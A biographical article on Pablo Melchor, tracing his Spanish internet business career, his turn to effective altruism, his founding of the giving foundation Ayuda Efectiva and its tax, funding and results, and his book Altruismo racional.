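# Pablo Melchor: from Spanish internet entrepreneur to founder of Ayuda Efectiva

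## Business career and the turn to effective altruism

Pablo Melchor is a Spanish entrepreneur who spent most of two decades in digital marketing and online retail before moving into philanthropy. He co-founded Ayuda Efectiva, a foundation through which donors in Spain give to highly cost-effective charities, and wrote the book *Altruismo racional* ("Rational altruism", 2025). He was still the foundation's president in October 2026, according to *La ayuda humanitaria anti-chiringuitos* (2026), an article in Libre Mercado, the business section of the Spanish news site Libertad Digital.

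This second career grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and do what helps others most. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill and the physician Bernadette Young founded one of its early organisations, Giving What We Can, in Oxford in 2009. Supporters hold that people's interests count equally wherever they live. They apply these ideas to careers as well as money, and across several cause areas, which are broad fields of problems such as global health or animal welfare. Effective giving, the part of EA that concerns donations, means giving to the charities that evidence suggests achieve the most per euro.

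Much of the evidence comes from GiveWell, a US non-profit that researches charities, mostly in global health, and estimates how much good a donation to each one does. GiveWell puts 70,000 hours a year into this research, according to Libre Mercado. The programmes it favours are often cheap and simple. An insecticide-treated bed net, which can protect a child from malaria, costs about €6. Vitamin A supplements cost about €2 per child per year and cut child deaths from all causes by around 10%.

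Prices like these are only the start of an estimate of cost-effectiveness, the good achieved per unit of money. Most children who receive a supplement would have survived without it, so the calculation also needs the number who would have died. If, for illustration, 10 of every 1,000 children in a region die in a given year and supplements reduce deaths by 10%, giving them to all 1,000 costs €2,000 and prevents one death. Averting a death therefore costs a thousand times as much as helping one child. GiveWell's estimates also allow for weaknesses in the evidence and for what other funders would have done. GiveWell estimates that the donations it directed to its top charities between 2009 and 2023 will avert more than 270,000 deaths, a figure that Melchor (2025) cited when announcing the book in *New Spanish-language book on "classical EA"*.

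Giving What We Can runs the 10% Pledge, a public promise to give at least a tenth of one's income to effective charities. The organisation began with 23 members. In August 2025, Melchor put the number of pledgers at nearly 10,000, from 116 countries, and in 2026 membership was above 11,500. Melchor has taken the pledge and promotes it as one of the organisation's ambassadors.

### Education and business career

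Melchor has a degree in business administration from the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid and took part in executive education at INSEAD, a business school in France. These facts and most of the list of jobs come from *Pablo Melchor*, a profile on The Org, a website of company organisation charts. The profile has no dates for any of the business posts, so their order is partly inferred.

Melchor's early jobs were in marketing, at the bank Argentaria and at Panda Software, a Spanish antivirus company. He has said that he had been an entrepreneur for 18 years when he first thought of setting up a foundation, in early 2018. That would mean he became an entrepreneur in about 2000, probably after the two marketing jobs.

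Crazy Labs, the interactive agency that Melchor founded in Madrid, belonged to the first generation of Spanish internet businesses. It advised companies on internet strategy and designed their websites. The Org calls it a leading agency in Spain, a phrase common in profiles of this kind, but its client list gives the claim some support. In July 2006 its clients included the savings bank Caja Madrid, the telephone group Telefónica, Procter & Gamble, Nintendo, Vodafone and Warner Brothers, according to ClickZ's *Execs & Accounts for July 14, 2006* (2006), a trade-press column on online marketing.

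The sale of the agency prompted that column. Nurun (2006), a digital marketing company listed in Toronto and controlled by the Canadian media group Quebecor Media, announced on July 11, 2006 that it had acquired Crazy Labs. Adweek, the advertising trade magazine, reported a price of about $2.5 million and a staff of 37. The price was for the whole agency, so it doesn't show how much Melchor received.

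Crazy Labs was a small purchase for Nurun, which had 595 staff worldwide and clients such as L'Oréal, Danone and Renault. It was Nurun's second acquisition of the year. Nurun already had offices in Barcelona, Paris and Milan, and Adweek presented the deal as a way to build up its business in Spain and the rest of Europe.

The sale is the best-documented event of Melchor's business life, because the buyer and two trade publications reported it at the time. Those reports are evidence about the company, but the evidence for Melchor's role as founder comes from The Org and his public biography, according to which he started two successful companies and sold one. Nothing in the contemporary reports conflicts with this.

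Melchor also worked for the buyer, Nurun, as vice-president of consulting, presumably after the sale. The name Crazy Labs long outlasted the independent agency. In August 2010 Nurun merged its two Spanish companies, with Nurun Crazy Labs absorbing Nurun España, according to *Anuncio de fusión por absorción* (2010), a notice in the Boletín Oficial del Registro Mercantil, Spain's official companies gazette. The French advertising group Publicis bought all of Nurun from Quebecor Media in 2014 for 125 million Canadian dollars, according to Wright's *Publicis Groupe Buys Nurun For $114 Million* (2014).

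Melchor also co-founded Regalador, an online gift shop, and was chief executive of Honest&Smart, a digital marketing and innovation consultancy. The Org credits him with co-founding Regalador but only with running Honest&Smart, so Regalador is more likely to be the second of the "two successful companies". At least some of his ventures had outside investors, and Melchor later went back to them to discuss a foundation.

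Asked in 2025 whether more people in effective altruism should start companies, Melchor called it an interesting option but warned that the odds are poor and the work can be extremely hard. He advised people to do it only if they really want to, often for reasons that are hard to explain. The same advice appears on his forum profile, *Pablo Melchor*.

### The discovery of 2018

Melchor dates his change of direction to 2018. Seven years later, he described it as "a forceful intellectual and moral shock" and a happy turning point. He had learned that one person could help thousands of people and save lives with little personal sacrifice, and he realised how little he had been doing for others until then.

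The illustrative figures for vitamin A show how this extravagant-sounding claim can hold. Someone who earns €40,000 and gives away a tenth has €4,000 a year to donate. At €2 per child, that pays for supplements for 2,000 children. With the supposed death rate of 10 in 1,000, it also prevents two deaths. The same donation therefore accounts for both the "thousands" and the "lives", because a great many people receive something cheap that saves a few of them. The donor never learns which few. The result depends on whether the estimates are sound, which is why an evaluator such as GiveWell matters so much to people who reason this way.

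Melchor's description of the moment is retrospective and comes from an announcement of a book built around the same idea, so he may have sharpened the story. The speed of what followed still makes it believable. By his own account, he read about effective altruism without stopping, decided that this was what he wanted to do, and then struggled to see how he could contribute. Early in 2018, he thought of creating a foundation in Spain aligned with the movement's ideas. After 18 years of starting businesses, he thought he might have a comparative advantage in creating new organisations, meaning that his efforts would count for most there relative to the other things he could do.

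He spent the next year and a half working mainly on community building before he set up the foundation. Community building is the movement's term for finding people interested in its ideas, bringing them together and helping them act.

### EA Spain

Melchor co-founded Effective Altruism Spain (EA Spain) in 2018. He names Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Moreno and Pablo Villalobos as partners in the work. The group was nicknamed "Jaime and the Pablos", which Melchor recalled with amusement in 2025. The Org lists him as a former president of EA Spain.

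Spain had little effective altruism community to build on. Williams, Brennan and Lara, who organised later groups in Madrid and Barcelona, count the 2018 Madrid group among the first known attempts to establish effective altruism in the country. They list language, culture and a lack of investment by the movement's main funders among the likely reasons it remained weaker there than in France or Germany.

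The Madrid group received some of that investment. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an Oxford organisation that supports the movement's community, opened a programme of community building grants in 2018. It advertised the grants in March, interviewed applicants in April and May, and made its decisions by June (CEA, 2018). The grants typically ranged from $5,000 to $100,000, according to CEA's *EA Community Building Grants* (2019), and the programme especially favoured groups that wanted to move from volunteers to full-time, paid organisers. If the Madrid grant came from this first round, as its date suggests, Melchor went from newcomer to funded organiser within about half a year.

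Melchor has said that the grant paid for part of his work in this period. It evidently covered about a year, as Williams and colleagues describe 12 months in which the group held weekly activities, several larger events and a weekend retreat. Melchor remembers a year and a half, most likely because he includes the months before the money arrived and some time after it ran out. The group also started a newsletter and accounts on Facebook and Twitter.

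Melchor, Sevilla and Villalobos organised the retreat, which took place in Cáceres, Extremadura, in June 2019. Around 12 people came, most of them from Madrid. *Announcing the first national EA retreat in Spain* (2025) lists goal setting, reflection, exercises in clear thinking of the kind popular in the rationality community, and lightning talks (very short presentations). The organisers' most vivid memory was the difficulty of finding vegan food. The turnout was modest for the high point of a funded year, but the next retreat, in 2025, drew only 22 people from across the country.

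Melchor changed course in the second half of 2019, and the group did not last long without him. The Centre for Effective Altruism's October 2019 list of groups whose grants it was renewing included no Spanish groups. The list covered only groups that had accepted an offer, so it does not show whether Madrid had applied. The weekly activities stopped during the pandemic, and Madrid had no formally coordinated group after 2020. New organisers, including Villalobos, revived it in 2024.

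It is hard to tell how much of this decline followed from Melchor's departure. Sevilla (2022), in *The Spanish-Speaking Effective Altruism community is awesome*, looked back on several fragmented efforts in Spain, Argentina and elsewhere, and thought that the community had languished because nobody was dedicated to nurturing it. He mainly based this on what happened after Sandra Malagón and Laura González sought a grant in 2021 to work on the Spanish-speaking community professionally. By the end of 2022, about 150 people had taken their online introductory course. On that reading, losing an organiser with time and funding harmed the community. But a small group that existed in Barcelona in 2019 stopped at about the same time, even though it had not lost Melchor. *EA Barcelona our first year of impact* lists the pandemic and changes of direction among the reasons that group did not survive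 2020.

The early efforts left no institution, but they did bring people into the movement. Sevilla names Melchor, the forecaster Nuño Sempere and the researcher Juan García as examples. Sevilla went on to direct Epoch, a research organisation that studies trends in artificial intelligence.

During this period, Melchor went twice to EA Global in London, one of the movement's main conferences, met community builders from many countries and got to know dozens of people in the international network. He had only just encountered effective altruism in early 2018, and in 2020 he said he was "very glad" he had not jumped straight into founding an organisation, because he had since come to understand the ideas much better.

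During the delay, Melchor also came to see his own strengths more clearly. He was new to community building, but he had started organisations before and had already made many of the usual mistakes. He has since said that he would have been the wrong person to start student groups in Spanish universities, but that his business experience, local fundraising contacts and some skill in communication made starting a foundation comparatively easy for him, though still hard. While running events in Madrid, he had kept describing the first idea to fellow entrepreneurs and to investors in his earlier companies, and several of them had offered support and seed funding. The Org dates his presidency of the foundation from November 2019.

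## Founding Ayuda Efectiva and how it works

Melchor presented Ayuda Efectiva to the wider effective altruism movement in November 2020 and explained why he had chosen a foundation over more community work. He had experience starting companies, and he hoped that giving would lead more people into effective altruism and give him something concrete to show anyone who asked what the movement does. He also wanted to do it, which he took to mean that he probably had other reasons he wasn't aware of.

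Another reason was that if he didn't start such an organisation in Spain, probably nobody would, though he conceded that this might also mean the idea was terrible. Much of the credit he can claim depends on whether he was right that nobody else would do it. If someone else had been about to found something similar, much of the money would have reached the same charities without him.

The circumstances of 2019 and 2020 support his case. Spain's effective altruism community was small, the Madrid group was about to stop meeting, and the offers of seed money came from investors and entrepreneurs who knew Melchor personally. His case gets weaker with each later year. By mid-2025, according to Moore and Hoeijmakers (2025) of Giving What We Can, more than 60 organisations worldwide were raising or directing money on these principles, many of them only a few years old. Giving What We Can's *Other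 effective giving organisations* lists national groups in Italy, France, Belgium, Denmark and Estonia. Ambitious Impact, an incubator for new charities, had started several effective giving organisations of its own.

Without Ayuda Efectiva, someone would probably have founded another Spanish fundraiser by now. But a later start would have meant years of lost donations. Ayuda Efectiva reached $1 million a year in about 2023, while none of Ambitious Impact's fundraisers had done so by mid-2025. So Melchor was probably right about 2020, though it is less clear that he was right about the following decade.

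### Registration and launch

Ayuda Efectiva launched publicly in June 2020, but The Org lists Melchor as its president from November 2019. The earlier date fits his remark in November 2020 that building the organisation had been his main focus for the past year. *Evidence of effectiveness and transparency of a few effective giving organisations* (Grilo, 2023), which compares four fundraisers, also counts Ayuda Efectiva's costs from 2019. The paperwork, which Melchor called "long and bumpy", would explain much of the gap between the two dates.

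The foundation's legal purpose was part of the difficulty. Many people in effective altruism favour cause neutrality, which means choosing between problems purely by how much good a donation can do and switching when the evidence changes. Melchor found this was "a non-starter" for a registered charity in Spain, so the foundation adopted three broad purposes: protecting human life and wellbeing, advancing animal welfare, and promoting effective altruism.

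The wording of the foundation's purposes left it room to expand. Melchor read "protecting human life" as covering existential risks, dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, although he accepted that any fixed list of purposes has limits. The third purpose also covered EA Spain's newsletter and social media accounts, which the foundation took over.

### How a donation reaches a charity

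Ayuda Efectiva launched with a single product, the Global Health Fund. A donor in Spain gives to the foundation, which divides the money among a pre-set selection of charities that GiveWell recommends and sends each its share as a grant. The donor then claims a deduction on their Spanish tax return. This is called regranting, because an organisation receives a donation in one country and passes it on as a grant to a charity in another. Donors can also pick individual charities, according to Giving What We Can's *Tax deductibility of donations*, which recommends Ayuda Efectiva to donors in Spain who want to support global health.

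Donations go through a Spanish foundation because only gifts to bodies registered in Spain qualify for the tax deduction. These bodies are foundations, and associations that are either certified as being of public utility or listed on the Spanish development agency's register.

An EU court has ruled that gifts to non-profits in other member states should be deductible too. After asking the foundation's tax advisers, Melchor reported that Spain had not changed its laws to match, so a donor who wanted the deduction would have to fight for it in court. He had earlier said that "only heroes can push through" the process. He also said the ruling would not help with gifts to American charities. Doneer Effectief, a Dutch counterpart, tackled the same problem by registering many effective charities in the Netherlands. With regranting, only the Spanish foundation has to satisfy the Spanish authorities.

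The fund relies heavily on GiveWell's judgement, which Melchor has defended in public. GiveWell planned to carry over part of the money it raised in 2021 because it expected to find better uses for it later. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty, objected that the needs were immediate. Melchor disclosed that his foundation depended on GiveWell's research and was about to offer GiveDirectly to its donors as well. He argued that GiveWell had become less of a charity recommender and more of a grantmaker, and that nobody expects a grantmaking foundation to hand out all its money at once. But he accepted that many people still saw GiveWell as a recommender, so its announcements could have unintended effects.

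### What a gift costs and what it achieves

Spain's deduction for donations comes off the tax bill, so it is worth the same to donors in every tax bracket, provided they owe enough tax. In 2025, Melchor explained that the first €250 of a person's giving carries an 80% deduction. A donor who gives €250 therefore gets €200 back, and the gift costs them €50.

Above €250, the deduction rate is lower. A December 2023 decree raised the deductions for gifts made from January 2024, according to the Catholic charity Cáritas' *Beneficios fiscales para socios y donantes particulares* (2024). The rate on the part above €250 is now 40%, or 45% for people who keep giving to the same organisation for three years or more. Giving What We Can's guide still lists 35% and 40%, but warns that its figures may be out of date. The table uses the 40% rate, and its last row shows the donor from the earlier example,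 who earns €40,000 and gives away a tenth.

| Gift | Refund on the first €250 (80%) | Refund on the rest (40%) | Cost to the donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| €250 | €200 | €0 | €50 |
| €1,000 | €200 | €300 | €500 |
| €4,000 | €200 | €1,500 | €2,300 |

With the tax deduction, giving €1,000 to a charity through Ayuda Efectiva can cost the donor €500. The Spanish treasury loses the other €500 in tax revenue.

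A ceiling limits the deduction for large gifts, but the guides give different figures for it. Cáritas gives 15% of taxable income, while Universidad Complutense de Madrid's *Guía de deducciones fiscales para donantes*, which also takes the decree into account, gives 10%. Neither ceiling affects a €1,000 gift from someone with a taxable income above €10,000. The difference could matter to people who have taken the 10% Pledge. A tenth of gross income is slightly more than a tenth of taxable income, and under the lower ceiling they would get no refund on the excess.

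In about 2021, Melchor cited GiveWell's estimate that saving a life costs $3,000 to $5,000. Grilo's figure for Helen Keller International's vitamin A programme in 2023, $3,500, falls within that range. If a euro is worth roughly a dollar, these estimates imply that three to five gifts of €1,000 avert one death. After tax, those gifts cost the donors €1,500 to €2,500 in total.

GiveWell's cost estimates for real programmes are higher than the €2,000 per death prevented in the simplified vitamin A calculation earlier, because GiveWell makes many more adjustments. Melchor listed several of the reasons for a newcomer on the movement's online forum: a treatment rarely works every time, its effects can fade, people don't always follow it, and death rates differ by region.

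The allowance for what other funders would have done can change quickly. The US government froze much of its foreign aid in January 2025, and GiveWell researchers later forecast a possible 35% fall in global health funding, according to Moore and Hoeijmakers. With fewer other funders, a private donation is more likely to pay for something that would otherwise not happen. But the cuts may also damage the health services that charities work through, so the cost of averting a death could rise or fall.

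"Saving a life" also needs some interpretation. Melchor pointed to a 2007 explanation by Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's founders. At the death rates of that time, a child in sub-Saharan Africa who survived to the age of five had about a 50% chance of reaching 60. Karnofsky concluded that, on average, saving two such children gives one person a full life that they would not have had. Melchor said that GiveWell's work was, as far as he could tell, unmatched in rigour. He thought it was most valuable for separating the best programmes from the rest, even if the exact figures are imperfect.

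Grilo doubts even the ranking, because saving lives changes the size of the human population, which affects animals and much else. Grilo argues that these indirect effects could outweigh the direct benefit or even make saving lives a net harm. A commenter replied that randomised trials support GiveWell's top charities, and that the evidence is much weaker for the projects Grilo prefers, which aim to reduce long-term risks to humanity. Trials can show whether bed nets prevent malaria, but no trial measures the indirect effects that worry Grilo. Most donors to the Global Health Fund presumably care first about saving children's lives, and the evidence for that benefit is strong.

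### Who pays for the foundation

Melchor set up Ayuda Efectiva like a start-up, with the lowest fixed costs he could manage. A group of local donors provided the seed money, and he planned to spend less than €10,000 a month in 2021. He accepted that the foundation might grow more slowly so that keeping it alive would not become a constant worry.

Donors to the Global Health Fund can add a voluntary contribution towards the foundation's own costs. In the first months they added 8% on average. This helped, but it could not have supported a young foundation on its own, because at that rate covering €10,000 a month would take €125,000 in monthly donations, or €1.5 million a year.

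Funders within the movement filled much of the gap. By July 2022 the foundation had received over $85,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, a group of grantmaking funds, according to Leo's *Ayuda Efectiva*, an entry in the forum's wiki. The largest known grants came from Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In February 2023 it gave $225,000 over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Ayuda Efectiva* (2023), and in 2024 it gave another $378,000, also over two years. This raised its support from $112,500 to $189,000 a year. The second grant ends in 2026, so renewing or replacing it is important for the foundation's budget.

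### The leverage ratio

Melchor said in 2020 that the foundation would judge itself by its leverage ratio, the money it moves to charities divided by its own operating expenses. If it spends €100,000 in a year and moves €300,000, the ratio is 3.

A commenter who worked with Effektiv Spenden, the German counterpart, worried that very low costs could limit this ratio, because a fundraiser that spends too little on finding donors may save €1 and lose €5 in donations. Melchor called the concern fair, gave the planned budget, and said the foundation could cover its own costs until it had results to show. His answer explains how the foundation would survive, but not whether a larger early budget would have raised more.

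The early results were weak. Grilo calculated that Ayuda Efectiva spent $273,000 through 2021 and raised $1.34 in donations for each dollar, which implies total donations of about $366,000. The ratio for 2021 alone was 1.72, while Effektiv Spenden had reached 61 and Giving What We Can 135.

Grilo warned against using these numbers to rank the organisations, since they were at different stages. Effektiv Spenden had become a professional organisation a year before Ayuda Efectiva, and Giving What We Can eight years before. The same commenter who defended GiveWell's charities added that donations to a new fundraiser often start low and then climb, so the trend is more informative than the average of the first three years.

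A ratio of 1.34 also counts donations that people would have made anyway. If half the money would have gone to the same charities without Ayuda Efectiva, the foundation would have caused only $0.67 of donations per dollar spent. Its funders would then have done more good by giving to the charities directly. Grilo suggested that a new fundraiser's early donors may mostly be people who already believed in effective giving.

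Melchor has said that most of Ayuda Efectiva's donors had no previous knowledge of effective altruism. In 2025, he added that many had distrusted existing charities and began giving significant amounts only when they discovered effective giving. As the founder, he is not a neutral source, but he knows the donors better than anyone outside the foundation does.

The ratio has probably improved since 2021. Open Philanthropy strongly prefers to pay no more than half of an organisation's budget, according to Moore and Hoeijmakers. If it followed that preference with its first grant, Ayuda Efectiva had a budget of at least $225,000 a year. Given the amounts Ayuda Efectiva moved, its leverage ratio would have been at most about 4 in 2023 and 6 in 2024. Open Philanthropy also looks for a return of more than 2, often more than 5, after adjusting for donations that would have happened anyway. It renewed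 and enlarged the grant, which suggests that it was satisfied, though it has not published its reasoning.

Grilo found no proper cost-effectiveness analysis by Ayuda Efectiva in 2023, or on checking again about two years later. The same was true of Effektiv Spenden, although one of its founders had mentioned a ratio of 20 or more for 2023. The omission is awkward for Ayuda Efectiva, which asks donors to choose charities by measured results and had named the leverage ratio as its own measure of success.

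### Results and newer causes

Ayuda Efectiva moved about $1 million in 2023 and $1.3 million in 2024. Moore and Hoeijmakers cite this growth, along with that of two other organisations, as evidence that national fundraisers can work. The other two grew faster over the same period. Doneer Effectief went from $2.7 million to $6.3 million, and Ge Effektivt doubled to $1.3 million in Sweden, which has less than a quarter of Spain's population. Ayuda Efectiva also took longer to reach its first million than the quickest national fundraisers, which needed two giving seasons, the end-of-year periods when donations peak.

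For 2025, *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) places the foundation between $1 million and $5 million, a range too wide to show whether it grew again. Donations to GiveWell's own Top Charities Fund, which supports similar charities, rose from $64 million to $126 million that year, according to GiveWell (2026).

Ayuda Efectiva initially focused almost entirely on global health, which Melchor considered the easier cause to introduce in Spain. In 2021, prompted by Andrés Jiménez Zorrilla, another member of the movement, it began to offer an animal welfare option. Melchor said the only question had always been when to add causes. By 2025, donations to causes beyond global health were still comparatively small, but he considered their growth significant. Many similar organisations also focus on global health. Excluding Open Philanthropy, about 60% of the money that effective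 giving organisations moved in 2024 went to global health and about 2% to animal welfare.

As president, Melchor now spends much of his time on outreach, and in 2025 promoting his book was his only priority for about six months. He tells founders of similar organisations that registering a charity and building a website to take donations is worth very little, though it can take a lot of work. In his view, the value comes from spreading the ideas that lead people to give, which is slow.

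When people ask how the foundation is doing, Melchor usually says he is "happy but not satisfied". He is pleased with the trend, and had told his board from the first day to expect a long-distance race. But he called the figures "still tiny" and said he would like them to be at least ten times higher, which would mean about $13 million a year based on the 2024 figure. Effektiv Spenden, which raises money in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, is the only comparable regional fundraiser to have passed that level, with about $30 million in 2025.

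## Altruismo racional and the public case for giving

Melchor's biggest attempt to raise those figures was a book, *Altruismo racional*, whose subtitle translates as "why we can help more and how to do it better". The book, from the publisher Arpa, went on presale in August 2025. Melchor expected the launch to be the largest publicity campaign Ayuda Efectiva had ever run, and promised to donate all his royalties to the foundation or through it.

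Melchor wrote *Altruismo racional* because Spanish readers had few other ways to learn about effective altruism. He thought most people in Spain who would find it interesting read some English, but that a whole book in English was too much effort. Translations hadn't filled the gap. Melchor cited the Spanish edition of Julia Galef's *The Scout Mindset*, a book about clear thinking, which had 9 Amazon reviews worldwide, and MacAskill's *Lo que le debemos al futuro* (2023), the Spanish edition of *What We Owe the Future*, which had 6. Review counts are a crude guide to sales, but MacAskill's book had been out for almost two years, and its publisher, Deusto, had advertised it with the names of Bill Gates and Elon Musk.

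Melchor had built a small following through podcasts. He had appeared in the first season of Kapital, a Spanish interview show, and in March 2022 on *Effective Help*, a podcast from the clothing brand Minimalism, where the topics included trust and the difference between feeling good and having an impact. He joked that within a bubble of a few thousand people, he had been interviewed "everywhere". Listeners told him to write a book. Then a publisher approached him, arguing that a Spanish author with a following would outsell an international figure whom few Spaniards knew.

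### Reception and results

Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher who has argued since the 1970s that people in rich countries should give far more, gave Melchor's *Altruismo racional* its most enthusiastic endorsement, ranking it among the best books in any language on acting effectively against global poverty. The data journalist Kiko Llaneras and the television newsreader Vicente Vallés also praised it. These quotations were chosen to sell the book, and the book argues for much the same conclusion as Singer's own work, so they can't replace independent reviews. Sales figures don't appear to be public.

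Melchor had expected modest sales. The average new non-fiction title in Spain sells very few copies, but a handful sell enormously, and he described his approach as "hits-based outreach", a bet on a small chance of a large result. If, for illustration, 5,000 people read the book and one in 500 started giving €4,000 a year, those ten donors would give €40,000 a year, about 3% of what Ayuda Efectiva moved in 2024. One philanthropist who read it and gave €500,000 would matter more than all ten. Melchor's hopes for the book accordingly included reaching philanthropists, selling in bulk to companies and finding readers across Latin America.

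The book's effect on donations is hard to see so far. By December 2025 Ayuda Efectiva had raised more than €4 million since its founding and saved more than 700 lives, according to Tengo un Plan's *Experto en Datos Mundiales* (2025), the notes to a podcast interview with Melchor. That is roughly €5,700 per life, a little above the GiveWell range he had cited, which is plausible for a foundation that also funds work with other aims. If the total was only just over €4 million, the known figures for earlier years leave at most about $2 million for 2025. On that figure, donations may have grown but had not multiplied as Melchor hoped. However, the total may have been out of date, and the interview came out on Christmas Day, before the giving season ended. Even a large rise would be difficult to credit to the book, because donations to GiveWell's Top Charities Fund nearly doubled in the same year.

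### The argument of the book

The book starts with the nearly 700 million people who live in extreme poverty, whom Melchor calls *los Olvidados*, the Forgotten. He thinks people in rich countries live in a bubble and ignore them more out of ignorance than malice, because they don't know how much they could do from where they are.

The next part of the argument concerns the reader's own wealth. More than half of the world's population earns less than 211 a month (presumably euros or dollars), according to a topic heading in the Tengo un Plan interview. Someone in Spain on €40,000 a year earns almost 16 times that. The gap matters because a sum that a Spanish donor would hardly miss can be large for the person who receives it. One of Melchor's examples is a programme that pays mothers the equivalent of one euro to have their children vaccinated, and some walk 13 kilometres to do so. The payment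 can be more than those mothers earn in a day, though it looks absurdly small from an office in Madrid.

Most of the distinctive material comes in the third step, where Melchor goes through the beliefs that stop people giving. He also questions supposed cure-alls such as education, microcredit and impact investing (investment meant to do good as well as earn a return). On education, he complains that donors and governments often pay for what is easy to count, such as children in school, which doesn't mean the children are learning. Libre Mercado reports his example from India, where some teachers drew a public salary and paid someone else half of it to teach in their place.

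The last step is effective giving, which Melchor presents as open to people in any occupation. The conclusion depends heavily on this step, because a reader could accept everything about poverty and wealth and still keep their money if they doubted that any charity could use it to save lives.

### "I already pay a lot of taxes"

Melchor discusses this objection in the book, and a segment of his January 2026 interview on Kapital, *K199. Pablo Melchor. Repensar la pobreza* (2026), was about living in a country with very high taxes. His reasoning is clearest on government aid. He argues that governments have no incentive to spend well in Niger because nobody there votes for them, so official aid mixes extremely useful programmes with a good deal of spending that achieves little. He doesn't conclude that governments should abolish aid, since sudden cuts also destroy the parts that work. He tells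 donors to inform themselves, measure, and give as carefully as they would invest.

This is a good answer to people who think the state is already dealing with the problem. It is a weaker answer to those who mean that they have contributed their fair share. A possible reply to them is that most of their taxes pay for services in Spain, and that the state refunds 80% of the first €250 they give. But the inefficiency of official aid doesn't settle the moral question of how much a person owes to strangers after paying tax.

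### "NGOs are a business"

Melchor concedes much of this charge. He told Libre Mercado in October 2026 that most donated money is badly spent, partly because of corruption but mainly because hardly anyone measures results. In his account, people respond to telethons, photographs of sponsored children and the latest disaster, and their money goes to places that nobody has analysed rigorously. He recommends choosing charities that can show what they achieve.

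Melchor makes this concession deliberately. The public image of NGOs in Spain is "quite bad", he has said, and a conversation often has to begin by admitting that there are reasons for this. The concession may also win over people who dislike charities for other reasons. In its headline, Libre Mercado promised humanitarian aid that was "anti-*chiringuitos*". A *chiringuito* is a beach bar, and in Spanish political slang it means a body that lives off public money and does little.

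Sánchez (2026) explains the distrust differently in *Del telemaratón solidario al odio a las ONG*, a podcast from the left-leaning news site elDiario.es. Sánchez describes organisations that once stood for solidarity and are now targets of popular anger, and attributes the change to an imported political playbook for changing Spain's social model. Both accounts could be partly right. Better evidence can reassure a donor who suspects waste, but it will do little to persuade someone who objects to NGOs on political grounds. A campaigner who says that most donations are wasted may even confirm that person's view.

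### The wedge

Melchor's approach to Spain follows from this low trust. He called the country a "tough market", with little culture of giving and a traditional outlook in some respects, and said that the way into such a market has to be shaped like a wedge. The thin end is asking people to give anything at all. Two larger requests follow: to choose charities by their results, and to count people far away as equal to people nearby. Concern for animals comes last. He thought that asking for this as well when Ayuda Efectiva launched would have been "just too much", and the foundation added its animal welfare option later.

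Spanish giving habits suggest that Melchor chose the right starting point. He says the average yearly donation is below €250, so the 80% deduction would apply to the whole amount and the average donor would end up paying less than €50. If people give so little at such a discount, price probably isn't the main obstacle, though some may not know about the deduction.

He also adapts his message to the listener, since a young, liberal, agnostic entrepreneur may need a very different conversation from their seventy-year-old, conservative, Catholic father. Melchor said the book likewise spends far more pages on bad arguments for dismissing charity altogether than English-language books on effective altruism do.

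One weakness of using effective giving to introduce people to effective altruism is that they may go no further. Melchor accepts this. He has said that effective giving can be a gateway to the rest of effective altruism or "a destination in itself", and that either would be valuable.

### Earning and giving

Effective altruists have long discussed "earning to give", which means choosing a well-paid career in order to donate much of the income. Melchor hardly ever talks about it and prefers to suggest that people "earn and give" by keeping the job they have, accepting that their income serves several purposes, and giving part of it away. He thinks that looking for the single most impactful career is great when it succeeds but extremely frustrating when it doesn't, and that giving offers people many more ways to help.

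He is similarly relaxed about local causes. The book recommends no Spanish NGOs, but it endorses a portfolio in which a large share of a person's giving goes to highly effective charities and smaller shares go to local projects or charities they feel attached to. A donor with €4,000 who kept a fifth for local causes could still pay for vitamin A supplements for 1,600 children instead of 2,000. Someone who applied cost-effectiveness strictly would object to leaving out the other 400. Melchor presumably expects that many people who would refuse the strict version will accept this one, and that without it they would give nothing.

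### Objections from within the movement

When Ayuda Efectiva started, many effective altruists were wary of mass media because journalists simplify and distorted ideas are hard to correct. They preferred to spread their ideas through long conversations and careful texts. Melchor hired a public relations agency anyway. He argued in 2020 that effective giving is harder to misrepresent than the rest of effective altruism, and that for a new organisation even slightly inaccurate coverage is often better than none. A commenter who had written about the need to convey ideas accurately agreed, reasoning that effective giving is close to what people already believe and that earlier attempts to spread it had done no particular harm.

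Media indifference was a bigger problem for Melchor than distortion. The Objective, an online newspaper, published *Solidaridad en tiempos de pandemia* in July 2020, with a subtitle about helping more with less, and the business daily Cinco Días followed in September with *El altruismo eficaz llega a España*. Five years later, Melchor described the Spanish mainstream media's interest in effective giving as "close to zero", though the book had brought some opportunities. He relied on podcast hosts and YouTubers, many of them now friends, and regarded launch events in Madrid, Barcelona and Valencia as a pleasant extra. This gets him long, friendly interviews, but it also means that few of his interviewers are independent. For example, Tengo un Plan runs a donation team with Ayuda Efectiva, and Kapital lists the foundation among its supporters.

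Another commenter thought that France, Italy and Portugal should follow Melchor's example, but said that some people believe effective altruism found the wrong audience in those countries and would rather fund groups in engineering and programming schools than write a new book. Melchor replied that it depends on the goal. He said that the "nerds" with the highest potential already spend hours reading in English and will discover effective altruism as easily as if they lived in California, while a book can reach everybody else.

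Melchor is probably too confident that nerds will find the movement on their own. It seems unlikely that everyone who took Malagón and González's Spanish-language introductory course would have found the movement without it. But the course and the book reach different people, so this isn't an argument against the book. He said that the book's results, good or bad, would be useful evidence for other countries.

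A reader also complained that the book leaves out farmed animals. Melchor agreed that their plight is important but denied that every book about doing good must mention it. He was considering a next project on animal suffering, which he said would probably leave out global poverty.

The book also omits AI safety and longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Melchor wanted the book to convey a single idea, that the reader has the power to save lives, and cut whatever didn't support it. He admitted that this could be a mistake, since a book may be an author's only chance to tell a reader everything. He offers no view of his own on AI in his forum comments or in the topic lists of the Tengo un Plan and Kapital interviews. However, *Announcing La bisagra de la historia, a Spanish-speaking podcast* lists him as an occasional contributor to the podcast,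 whose first episode was about existential risk from language models.

### GiveWell against GiveDirectly

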